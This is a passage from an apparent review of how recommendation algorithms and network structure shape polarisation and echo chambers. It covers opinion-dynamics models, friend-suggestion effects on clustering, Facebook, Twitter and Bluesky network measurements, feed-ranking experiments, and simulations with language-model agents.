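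In Zhao and colleagues' model, seeing another opinion either brings a user closer to it or leaves the user's opinion unchanged. In Araújo's (2026) *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, very distant opinions can also push users away. Opinions run from −1 to 1. Users move towards opinions less than 0.3 from their own, ignore those between 0.3 and 0.9 away, and move away from anything more distant. Each user has ten slots for accounts, which the platform keeps refilling.

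| Accounts the platform prefers | Final variance of opinions (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| any, regardless of opinion | 0.98 |
| those at a provocative distance of about 0.8 | 0.89 |
| those with similar opinions | 0.66 |

People polarised most on the platform that ignored opinions and least on the one that showed them similar opinions. If there are two camps, at −0.6 and 0.6, the platform that ignores opinions gives half of a user's places to the other camp, and each of these pushes the user's opinion further from the centre. The platform that prefers similar opinions gives the other camp under 1% of the places, which slows polarisation but does not stop it.

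On the neutral platform, users in the two camps followed both sides equally and still saw opinions they strongly disliked, so the camps were not echo chambers. When recommendations favoured similar opinions, the camps ended up less extreme but almost completely separate. Recommendations can therefore reduce polarisation while strengthening echo chambers.

Without repulsion, the ranking of the two platforms reverses. Random contacts merged many small opinion groups into a few, while a preference for similar accounts kept them fragmented. The choice between the platforms therefore depends on how people react to opinions they strongly dislike. The evidence for repulsion is mixed. Araújo notes that some studies of changing friendship networks support it, while controlled laboratory experiments have found little sign of it. When Santos and colleagues considered a population in which some people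 move toward the other side and others move away from it, connecting people with few common friends moderated opinions.

### How friend suggestions raise clustering

Every accepted friend-of-a-friend suggestion closes at least one triangle. In the five-person network from the beginning, Dev and Ana are both friends with Cleo but not with each other. If they become friends, the clustering of the network rises from 0.43 to 0.60.

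But a new friend also brings new pairs of friends, and most of them may be strangers. Suppose someone has k friends and a clustering of C, and gains a friend with whom they share s mutual friends. The newcomer adds k pairs, of which s are linked, so this person's clustering rises only if

s/k > C.

If a person has ten friends and a clustering of 0.4, a new friend raises that clustering only if the two have at least five mutual friends. With one mutual friend it falls to 0.35, and with six it rises to 0.44. Each mutual friend's own clustering always rises, because two of their friends now know each other.

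This explains a surprising result by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*. They simulated a growing network in which newcomers link to some strangers and then to some friends of friends, and added an algorithm that recommends random friends of friends to everyone, with users accepting half of the suggestions. The algorithm lowered clustering compared with the same network without recommendations, whereas methods that favour people with many mutual friends raised it.

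The random suggestions also reduced the separation between the two groups in the simulation. The two random groups at the start of this section show how this can happen. One in six existing links crosses to the other group, but a friend of a friend belongs to the other group one time in three, and a complete stranger half the time. Friend-of-a-friend links therefore mix the groups more than the existing links do, but less than random links would. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Abebe and co-workers, which found that closing triangles can reduce segregation compared with the original network and still increase it compared with adding random links.

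In Zhang and colleagues' main runs, recommendations based on similar traits instead raised both clustering and the separation between groups. However, these recommendations lowered clustering when the members of each group were very similar to one another.

The changes also persisted after the recommendations stopped. A newcomer who befriends someone finds further friends through that person's links, including those the algorithm created, so clustering and separation moved back towards their natural course more slowly than they would have without this indirect effect. Friend-of-a-friend suggestions at first made the numbers of friends more equal, but after the suggestions ended the numbers became much more unequal, because people who had joined earlier kept their extra links and newcomers got none.

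Facebook's introduction of "people you may know" considerably increased both the number of new links and the proportion that closed a triangle, according to an earlier study cited by Aiello and Barbieri (2017) in *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*.

Perra and Rocha consider correlated contact patterns key to echo chambers, and their filter had its largest effect on clustered rings. An algorithm that ranks friend recommendations by mutual friends can create such patterns. None of the models in this section combines such an algorithm with a filter on existing friends' posts, but the ring results suggest that clustering created by the recommendations could strengthen the filter's effect.

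Suppose a user on the ring has six nearby friends and a shortcut to a distant person, who has six nearby friends of their own. The user then has 12 friends of friends, six near and six far away. Each distant one shares only the shortcut friend with the user. On either side of the user, the person four places away shares three friends with the user, the person five places away shares two, and the person six places away shares one.

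| How the algorithm chooses | Chance of suggesting a distant person |
|---|---|
| at random among friends of friends | 50% |
| in proportion to mutual friends (η = 1) | 33% |
| in proportion to their cube (η = 3) | 8% |
| always the person with the most | 0% |

If the user drops a random old friend for each new one, they will eventually lose the shortcut, and an algorithm with strong ranking will rarely recommend another. The algorithm would gradually close off the local neighbourhoods that shortcuts had opened up, and a preference filter could then hide the few remaining posts the user disagrees with.

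## What real platforms and experiments with people show

Real platforms combine network properties that the models mostly keep separate, and their users have far more friends than the six in the models. In experiments, people are also much harder to persuade than the simulated users.

### Facebook and Twitter: the older measurements

Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2011), in *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph*, analysed all 721 million people who were active on Facebook in May 2011 and had at least one friend there. The mean number of friends was 190 and the median was 99. A small minority had thousands, up to Facebook's limit at the time of 5,000. On logarithmic axes the distribution curves downwards, whereas a power law would be a straight line. Facebook therefore had hubs, but much smaller ones than a power law would produce in a population of that size.

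In 2011, two Facebook users were 4.7 steps apart on average, and 99.6% of all pairs were within six steps. *Three and a half degrees of separation* (2016), Facebook's study of its 1.59 billion users, put the average at 4.57 steps. In such a network, the number of people a user can reach grows very quickly with each step. A user with 100 friends had 27,500 friends of friends in 2011, but would have only 100 on a ring where everyone is linked to their 100 nearest neighbours.

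The network also had many triangles. For users with 100 friends, 14% of the pairs of friends were friends with each other, so a user shared about 14 mutual friends with each friend on average. The percentage was higher for users with fewer friends. *A Walk in Facebook* (2009) gives an average of 16% over all users, well above the median of 4% that Zarei and colleagues cite for online networks.

Twitter's links go one way, from a follower to the account they follow. Myers, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Information Network or Social Network?*, studied its 175 million active users in the second half of 2012. The median user followed 39 accounts and had 16 followers, while the most popular account had 14.7 million. The average path along the follow links was 4.05 steps. When only mutual follows counted as links, the average path was 4.17 steps. In this mutual network, clustering was 0.23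 for users with five contacts. For users with 100 contacts it was about 0.14, the same as on Facebook.

### Newer measurements from Bluesky

The best recent data come from Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter that opened in 2023 and lets anyone download its follow links. *A Blue Start* (Smith, Amburg and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.42 billion follows among 36.4 million accounts, up to October 2025. Each account follows 66 others on average, but 13.6 million have no followers and one has 28 million.

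That one account, probably Bluesky's own, shows why short paths need careful interpretation. About 77% of the accounts in the network follow it, so if we ignore the direction of the links, about 59% of all pairs are at most two steps apart through this account alone. Two of its followers may have nothing else in common, and opinions can spread between them along this path only if the account passes them on.

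Bluesky's follow network is more clustered than a random network, but how much more depends on which random network is used for comparison. Quelle and Bovet (2024), in *Bluesky*, used a randomised version of the follow network in which each user kept the same number of links. The real clustering peaked at about ten times the random value in 2023, then fell as new users arrived. Seckin, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Bluesky*, found clustering orders of magnitude above random in data up to February 2025, but their random network matched only the total numbers of users and links and had no hubs. Hubs create some triangles by chance, and only the first comparison accounts for these, so it is the fairer test of whether people's contacts tend to know each other.

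Seckin and colleagues also tracked the mean of the squared follower counts divided by the square of the mean follower count. In the voter model, hubs shorten the time to full agreement by the factor μ₁²/μ₂, which is the inverse of this ratio. The ratio and another measure of inequality both rose strongly after the US election of November 2024, so hubs were becoming more important as the platform grew.

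*PolitiSky24* (2025) gives exact values for a smaller network of about 8,000 politically active Bluesky users, linked when one liked another's post. Each user had 206 links on average, so paths were short, as expected, but clustering was 13 times that of a comparable random network.

| Network | Links per user | Clustering | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook friendships, 2011 | mean 190, median 99 | 0.14 at 100 friends | 4.7 |
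| Twitter, mutual follows, 2012 | median 13 | 0.14 at about 100 contacts | 4.17 |
| Bluesky follows, 2023–2025 | mean 66 | up to 10 times random | short |
| Bluesky likes among political users | mean 206 | 0.32 | 2.2 |

### What these numbers do to the predictions

All these platforms have clustering, short paths and hubs, but none of Perra and Rocha's five networks has all three. No single one of those networks is therefore enough to predict what a preference filter would do on Facebook.

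The number of friends also matters. If everyone on a Watts-Strogatz ring has 100 links instead of six, the clustering is 0.74 without rewiring. By the (1 − g)³ rule, rewiring about 43% of the links lowers it to Facebook's 0.14. For 721 million people, the usual estimate for random networks, log N / log k, gives an average path of 4.4 steps, close to the measured 4.7. By this comparison, Facebook lies between the ring with 1% rewiring, which developed strong domains, and the fully rewired ring, which developed almost none.

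Under plain copying, it would behave like the fully rewired ring. If we trace the opinions of two friends back to their sources, each step has only about a 1% chance of landing on the other person's position, because everyone has 100 friends to copy. After two or three steps, a shortcut carries the chains far apart. They share a source about 2% of the time, which puts the interface density at 0.49, hardly below the 0.5 expected by chance. (This is a derivation from the voter model, not a measurement.)

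Unlike a rewired ring, Facebook has communities, which Ugander and colleagues found largely follow nationality. If two countries start with different opinions and have few friendships between them, copying will take a long time to remove the difference. Domains on such a platform would therefore more likely reflect old divisions than grow out of a random mixture.

The preference filter's effect would depend on how many posts people see. In Perra and Rocha's model, if a feed has 20 places and a user's friends are evenly split in opinion, 40 friends are enough for the user to freeze at a typical first visit. Half of Facebook's users had at least 99 friends, so most people would freeze before their neighbourhoods had time to become alike, and the filter would preserve a random scatter of opinions.

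With 300 places, as on Facebook in 2013, it would take 600 friends. The median Facebook user, with 99 friends and 300 places, has about the same ratio of friends to places as a simulated user in the main runs, with six friends and 20 places.

### How far attention travels

In the simulation, users see only their friends' posts. *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (Failla, Mesina and Rossetti, 2026) provides data on how well this describes real behaviour. It examines 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes by 1.1 million users between February and September 2023, when Bluesky's default feed showed posts by followed accounts, newest first.

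In 62.3% of these interactions, the user already followed the author. In another 12.2%, the user followed an account that had reposted the post. In 18.3%, the user followed someone who followed the author, and in the remaining 7.2%, the author was further away in the network. The simulation's assumption is therefore right for roughly three in five interactions, or three in four if we count reposts.

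In total, 80.6% of interactions stayed within two steps (the first and third groups combined), compared with 22.4% expected in a random network that keeps each account's expected number of links. So people's attention is far more local than the short paths suggest. The default feed did not rank posts by opinion, so explaining this does not require a preference filter. Two steps can still cover thousands of accounts, so people are not necessarily paying attention only to a small circle. The data also leave out anything people read without reacting to it.

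The distant 7.2% may still matter. After first interacting with an unfollowed account two steps away, users followed it within 30 days in 11.9% of cases, compared with 3.3% for more distant accounts. Most distant contacts are therefore brief. In the voter model, changing contacts like these are effective at breaking up like-minded regions, and they could do the same here if they change anyone's mind. But they are unevenly spread across users. Among users who had at least ten interactions with accounts they neither followed nor saw reposted, 23% produced three quarters of all such interactions.

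### Assigning people to networks

Observing a platform cannot show whether its structure changes behaviour, because people choose their own contacts. Damon Centola avoided this problem in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010) by assigning the contacts himself. He recruited 1,528 people for an online health community and gave each a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies". He placed some people in clustered lattices and others in random networks, with the same number of buddies per person in both. When someone registered for a health forum, their buddies received a message about it.

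Centola ran six pairs of networks, one clustered and one random in each pair, with about 130 people in each network. On average, 54% of people registered in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were more likely to register after hearing that several buddies had registered than after hearing that one had.

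The experiment tests whether one contact influences a person as much as several do. For people who copy a random friend, the number of contacts makes no difference if the share of friends who have adopted the behaviour is the same. The results support reinforcement by several contacts, the main idea of complex contagion, but the effect is much milder than a strict threshold would produce. If everyone had needed two registered buddies, the behaviour should hardly have spread in the random networks, but it reached more than a third of the people there.

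Centola's experiment provides only limited evidence about echo chambers, for two reasons. Registration was a single decision with no rival behaviour, so nobody could convert a registered person back. The experiment's comparison also cannot separate the effect of triangles from that of nearby contacts, a limitation it shares with the comparison between the clustered and fully rewired rings.

In *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010) had 36 participants in each session choose colours on computers. Participants saw only their network neighbours' current colours and could change their own as often as they liked. In one task, they all had to choose the same colour before time ran out. The networks ranged from tightly knit groups with few links between them to networks with many randomly rewired links.

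Agreement became easier as more links were rewired. The experiment tests the effect of shortcuts directly, and its result matches the voter model, in which small worlds reach unanimity sooner than rings. The model also predicts a long period of widespread disagreement in small worlds, but this would be hard to see with 36 people because the length of that period is proportional to the population.

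In a second task, the same participants had to choose a colour *different* from each neighbour's, and more rewiring made this harder. So the effect of the network depended on what people were trying to do, much as the effect of a filter depends on whether people copy a friend or follow the majority. The participants were also paid when the whole group succeeded, an incentive to give in that people arguing about politics do not have.

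### Changing people's feeds

Other experiments change what people see without changing the network. The largest took place around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some participants a newest-first feed instead of the usual ranking for about three months. The study had 23,391 participants on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram, including those who kept the normal feed. People with the newest-first feed spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they also saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, either in people's views on issues or in their feelings towards the other party.

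This is close to comparing a ranked feed with Perra and Rocha's newest-first rule, although Facebook's ranking depends on much more than political agreement. The normal feed also changed during the study because Meta took emergency measures against misinformation.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that came closer to switching off a preference filter. For three months, the researchers showed some of the 23,377 participants less content from friends, pages and groups with similar politics, reducing it from 54% to 36% of what they saw. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed noticeably, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

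For the models, the most informative part of this result is how little people's opinions changed. A simulated user who sees 18 percentage points fewer supporting posts, with opposing posts in their place, becomes 18 points more likely to switch opinion at every visit. The comparison is inexact because opposing views replaced only part of the missing content, and much of what people see on Facebook isn't political. But if real users behaved like simulated ones, the effect would still have been large within days. Real political opinions are much more stable than simulated ones, so a platform that has existed for years may be at an earlier stage than step 500 of the simulation.

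Feelings seem to respond faster than opinions to changes in a feed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people on X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic measures, and the extension moved these posts up or down. After ten days, people who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

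The extension selected posts by their tone, without checking whether the user agreed with them, so we can learn little about preference filters from the result. But it shows that a feed can have an effect within days. It also suggests one reason the 2020 studies found so little, which is that a feed with fewer like-minded sources can be just as hostile.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that the algorithm changed the network itself by influencing whom users follow. In 2023, they assigned nearly 5,000 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on several current issues. People who switched in the opposite direction did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists,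 and they kept following them after switching it off.

One would expect this asymmetry if feeds influence links and links outlast feed settings. It also means that comparing "algorithm on" with "algorithm off" underestimates the algorithm's total effect when people in the "off" group keep the contacts the algorithm gave them. If people replace contacts faster than they change opinions, the network may separate first, as in Zhao and colleagues' simulation.

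### Why individual feed experiments miss domains

A domain consists of many people who have influenced each other. Changing one person's feed leaves everyone else's unchanged, so it does not start the process that could build or dissolve a domain.

We could run this kind of experiment inside Perra and Rocha's simulation by giving a few scattered users on a clustered ring the random feed and leaving everyone else with the preference filter. We would then compare the average share of friends who hold A in the two groups. The shares should be practically the same, because the treated users' friends still have the filter. The experiment would find no effect on the simulation's own measure of echo chambers, even with settings at which the filter has a strong effect when everyone has it.

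The 2020 studies are very close to this situation. In 2011, Facebook had 149 million active users in the United States, with an average of 214 American friends each. If 23,000 participants were scattered at random among them, each would have an average of 0.03 friends in the study, so almost no participant's change of opinion could spread to another participant and back.

A larger sample would not help much if the platform still assigned people one by one. If it gave a random half of its users a new feed, someone with six friends would have a 1 in 64 chance that all six had it, and someone with 100 friends would have almost no chance. Assigning whole communities works better. In the network of political blogs that Peralta and colleagues used, about 90% of a blog's links stay on its own side, so if a blog's whole side received the new feed, about nine in ten of its contacts would have it too.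 But the number of communities then limits the sample size, and two sides of a political divide differ in much more than their feeds.

Duration is also a problem. On a ring with six links per person, plain copying lowers the interface density from 0.5 to 0.18 in about ten updates per person. If people seriously reconsidered a political opinion once a year, that would take about a decade.

The null results are therefore evidence against the claim that a one-sided feed quickly makes its reader more partisan. They don't show whether feeds that everyone has used for years have changed who agrees with whom.

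### Do people respond mainly to similar opinions?

In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the tolerance limit in bounded-confidence models, the distance beyond which people ignore opinions that differ from their own. They estimated opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 in three kinds of data: replies about US politics on Reddit, replies to Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccination, and follow links among Twitter users who discussed contentious US topics.

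For each user, the researchers measured the range of the contacts' opinions and their average distance from the user's own opinion. For example, if a user's opinion is 0.3 and the contacts' opinions are 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5, the range is 0.3 and the average distance is 0.12. The researchers then compared these values with those for the same number of randomly chosen contacts.

The real ranges were narrower in all three data sets. In the reply data, the difference in range was a medium effect, about 0.6 standard deviations, and the difference in average distance was a small one, about 0.2. A stricter test drew the random contacts from an interval as narrow as the user's real one. On Reddit, 55% to 58% of users were still closer on average to their real contacts than to the random ones (50% would mean no preference). In the follow data, the figure was generally above 60%.

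People's contacts do resemble them, but only weakly in the reply data. A strict filter that hides almost everything a person disagrees with would poorly describe whom people on Reddit talk to. Replies can also be hostile, so a reply does not imply approval.

Luan and colleagues conclude that follow links connect more like-minded people than replies do. However, their follow data cover more divided topics than their reply data, and they estimated opinions in the follow data from the websites people linked to instead of from the wording of posts. Quelle and Bovet compared both kinds of link for the same group of Bluesky users and found the opposite: users were politically closer to the accounts they replied to than to the accounts they followed. This comparison is cleaner, but nearly everyone in it was left of centre, so neither kind of link could connect people with very different politics.

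Bluesky users did split over a more divisive issue, the Israel-Palestine conflict. Among 30,048 users who had posted about it at least five times, Quelle and Bovet found two clusters, one mostly pro-Palestinian and one pro-Israeli, in which people followed and replied to users with similar views. Only 139,000 of about five million users had ever liked an alternative feed, which suggests that most had the newest-first feed, although likes are an imperfect measure of use. Like-minded groups can evidently exist without a preference filter, just as domains formed under the random feed on the clustered rings.

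None of these data show how the similarity arose. People may choose contacts they agree with, algorithms may suggest such contacts, or friends may come to agree over time, as neighbours on a ring do under plain copying. Luan and colleagues say they can't separate users' choices from the effects of recommendations. They also note that an earlier analysis of the Reddit data found only limited support for the bounded-confidence model's assumption that people move towards the similar opinions they encounter.

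### Networks of language-model agents

Some researchers now replace simulated agents that copy opinions with language models that read posts and write their own. *Decoding Echo Chambers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) placed such models in random, small-world and scale-free networks, where a recommendation algorithm influenced whom they interacted with. The simulation reproduced polarisation and echo chambers. But it used the same standard networks as older simulations, none of which combines strong clustering with hubs.

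Letting the agents build their own network has not solved this problem. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) found that the networks produced by several such simulators are extremely sparse and poorly connected. The networks from two of them, OASIS and BotSim, had almost no clustering. If a filter's effect depends on triangles or nearby contacts, such a simulator could show a weak effect because its network has few of either.

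Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, also let agents choose whom to follow, on a simple platform without a complex ranking algorithm. Like-minded groups and a few dominant accounts formed anyway. Several changes to the platform, including a chronological feed, helped only modestly, and some made other problems worse. Because the network forms during the simulation, the result supports the view that feeds and links shape each other, but it cannot show what the same feed would do on a different network.

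AI agents on Moltbook, a live social site for them, formed a more realistic network. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) maps the replies among 5,981 agents. The average path was 2.91 steps, the clustering was 0.47, and a few hubs attracted many of the replies. So the combination of properties found on human platforms can also arise among language models. However, only about 20% of the links went both ways, compared with 30% to 70% on some human platforms. The paper's network measures also do not include the agents' opinions.

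Language-model agents may also not change opinion as people do. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2024), Chuang, Goyal and colleagues found that agents tended to converge on scientifically accurate views, even when they played people who doubted those views. Opinions stayed divided when the researchers instructed the agents to favour information that confirmed their beliefs. The instructions can therefore determine whether domains form, much as the copying rule does in simpler models.

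### The missing experiment

None of the experiments with people described here varied both the feed and the network. Centola controlled the network, as did Judd and colleagues, but they showed everyone all the relevant information about their contacts. In the studies on Facebook, Instagram and X, researchers controlled the feed but not the network. So far, the evidence that the two interact, which is the main result of Perra and Rocha's simulation, comes only from models.

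Researchers could test this in a small experiment by building clustered and random networks in equal numbers, each with about 130 people who have six contacts apiece, as Centola did. Participants would choose repeatedly between two options they don't feel strongly about, and each would see the current choices of only three contacts. In half of the networks of each type, the researchers would pick those three at random. In the other half, they would give priority to contacts who agree with the participant.

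If people copy in proportion to what they see, the clustered networks with random display should develop clear domains within about ten rounds, with an interface density near 0.18, compared with 0.40 in the random networks. With the filter, about two thirds of the participants would start with at least three agreeing contacts and see no reason to change. Domains in the clustered networks should then be smaller than with random display, as in the simulation runs with short timelines. Larger domains would mean that people do something the copying models leave out, such as growing more confident each time they see others agree.
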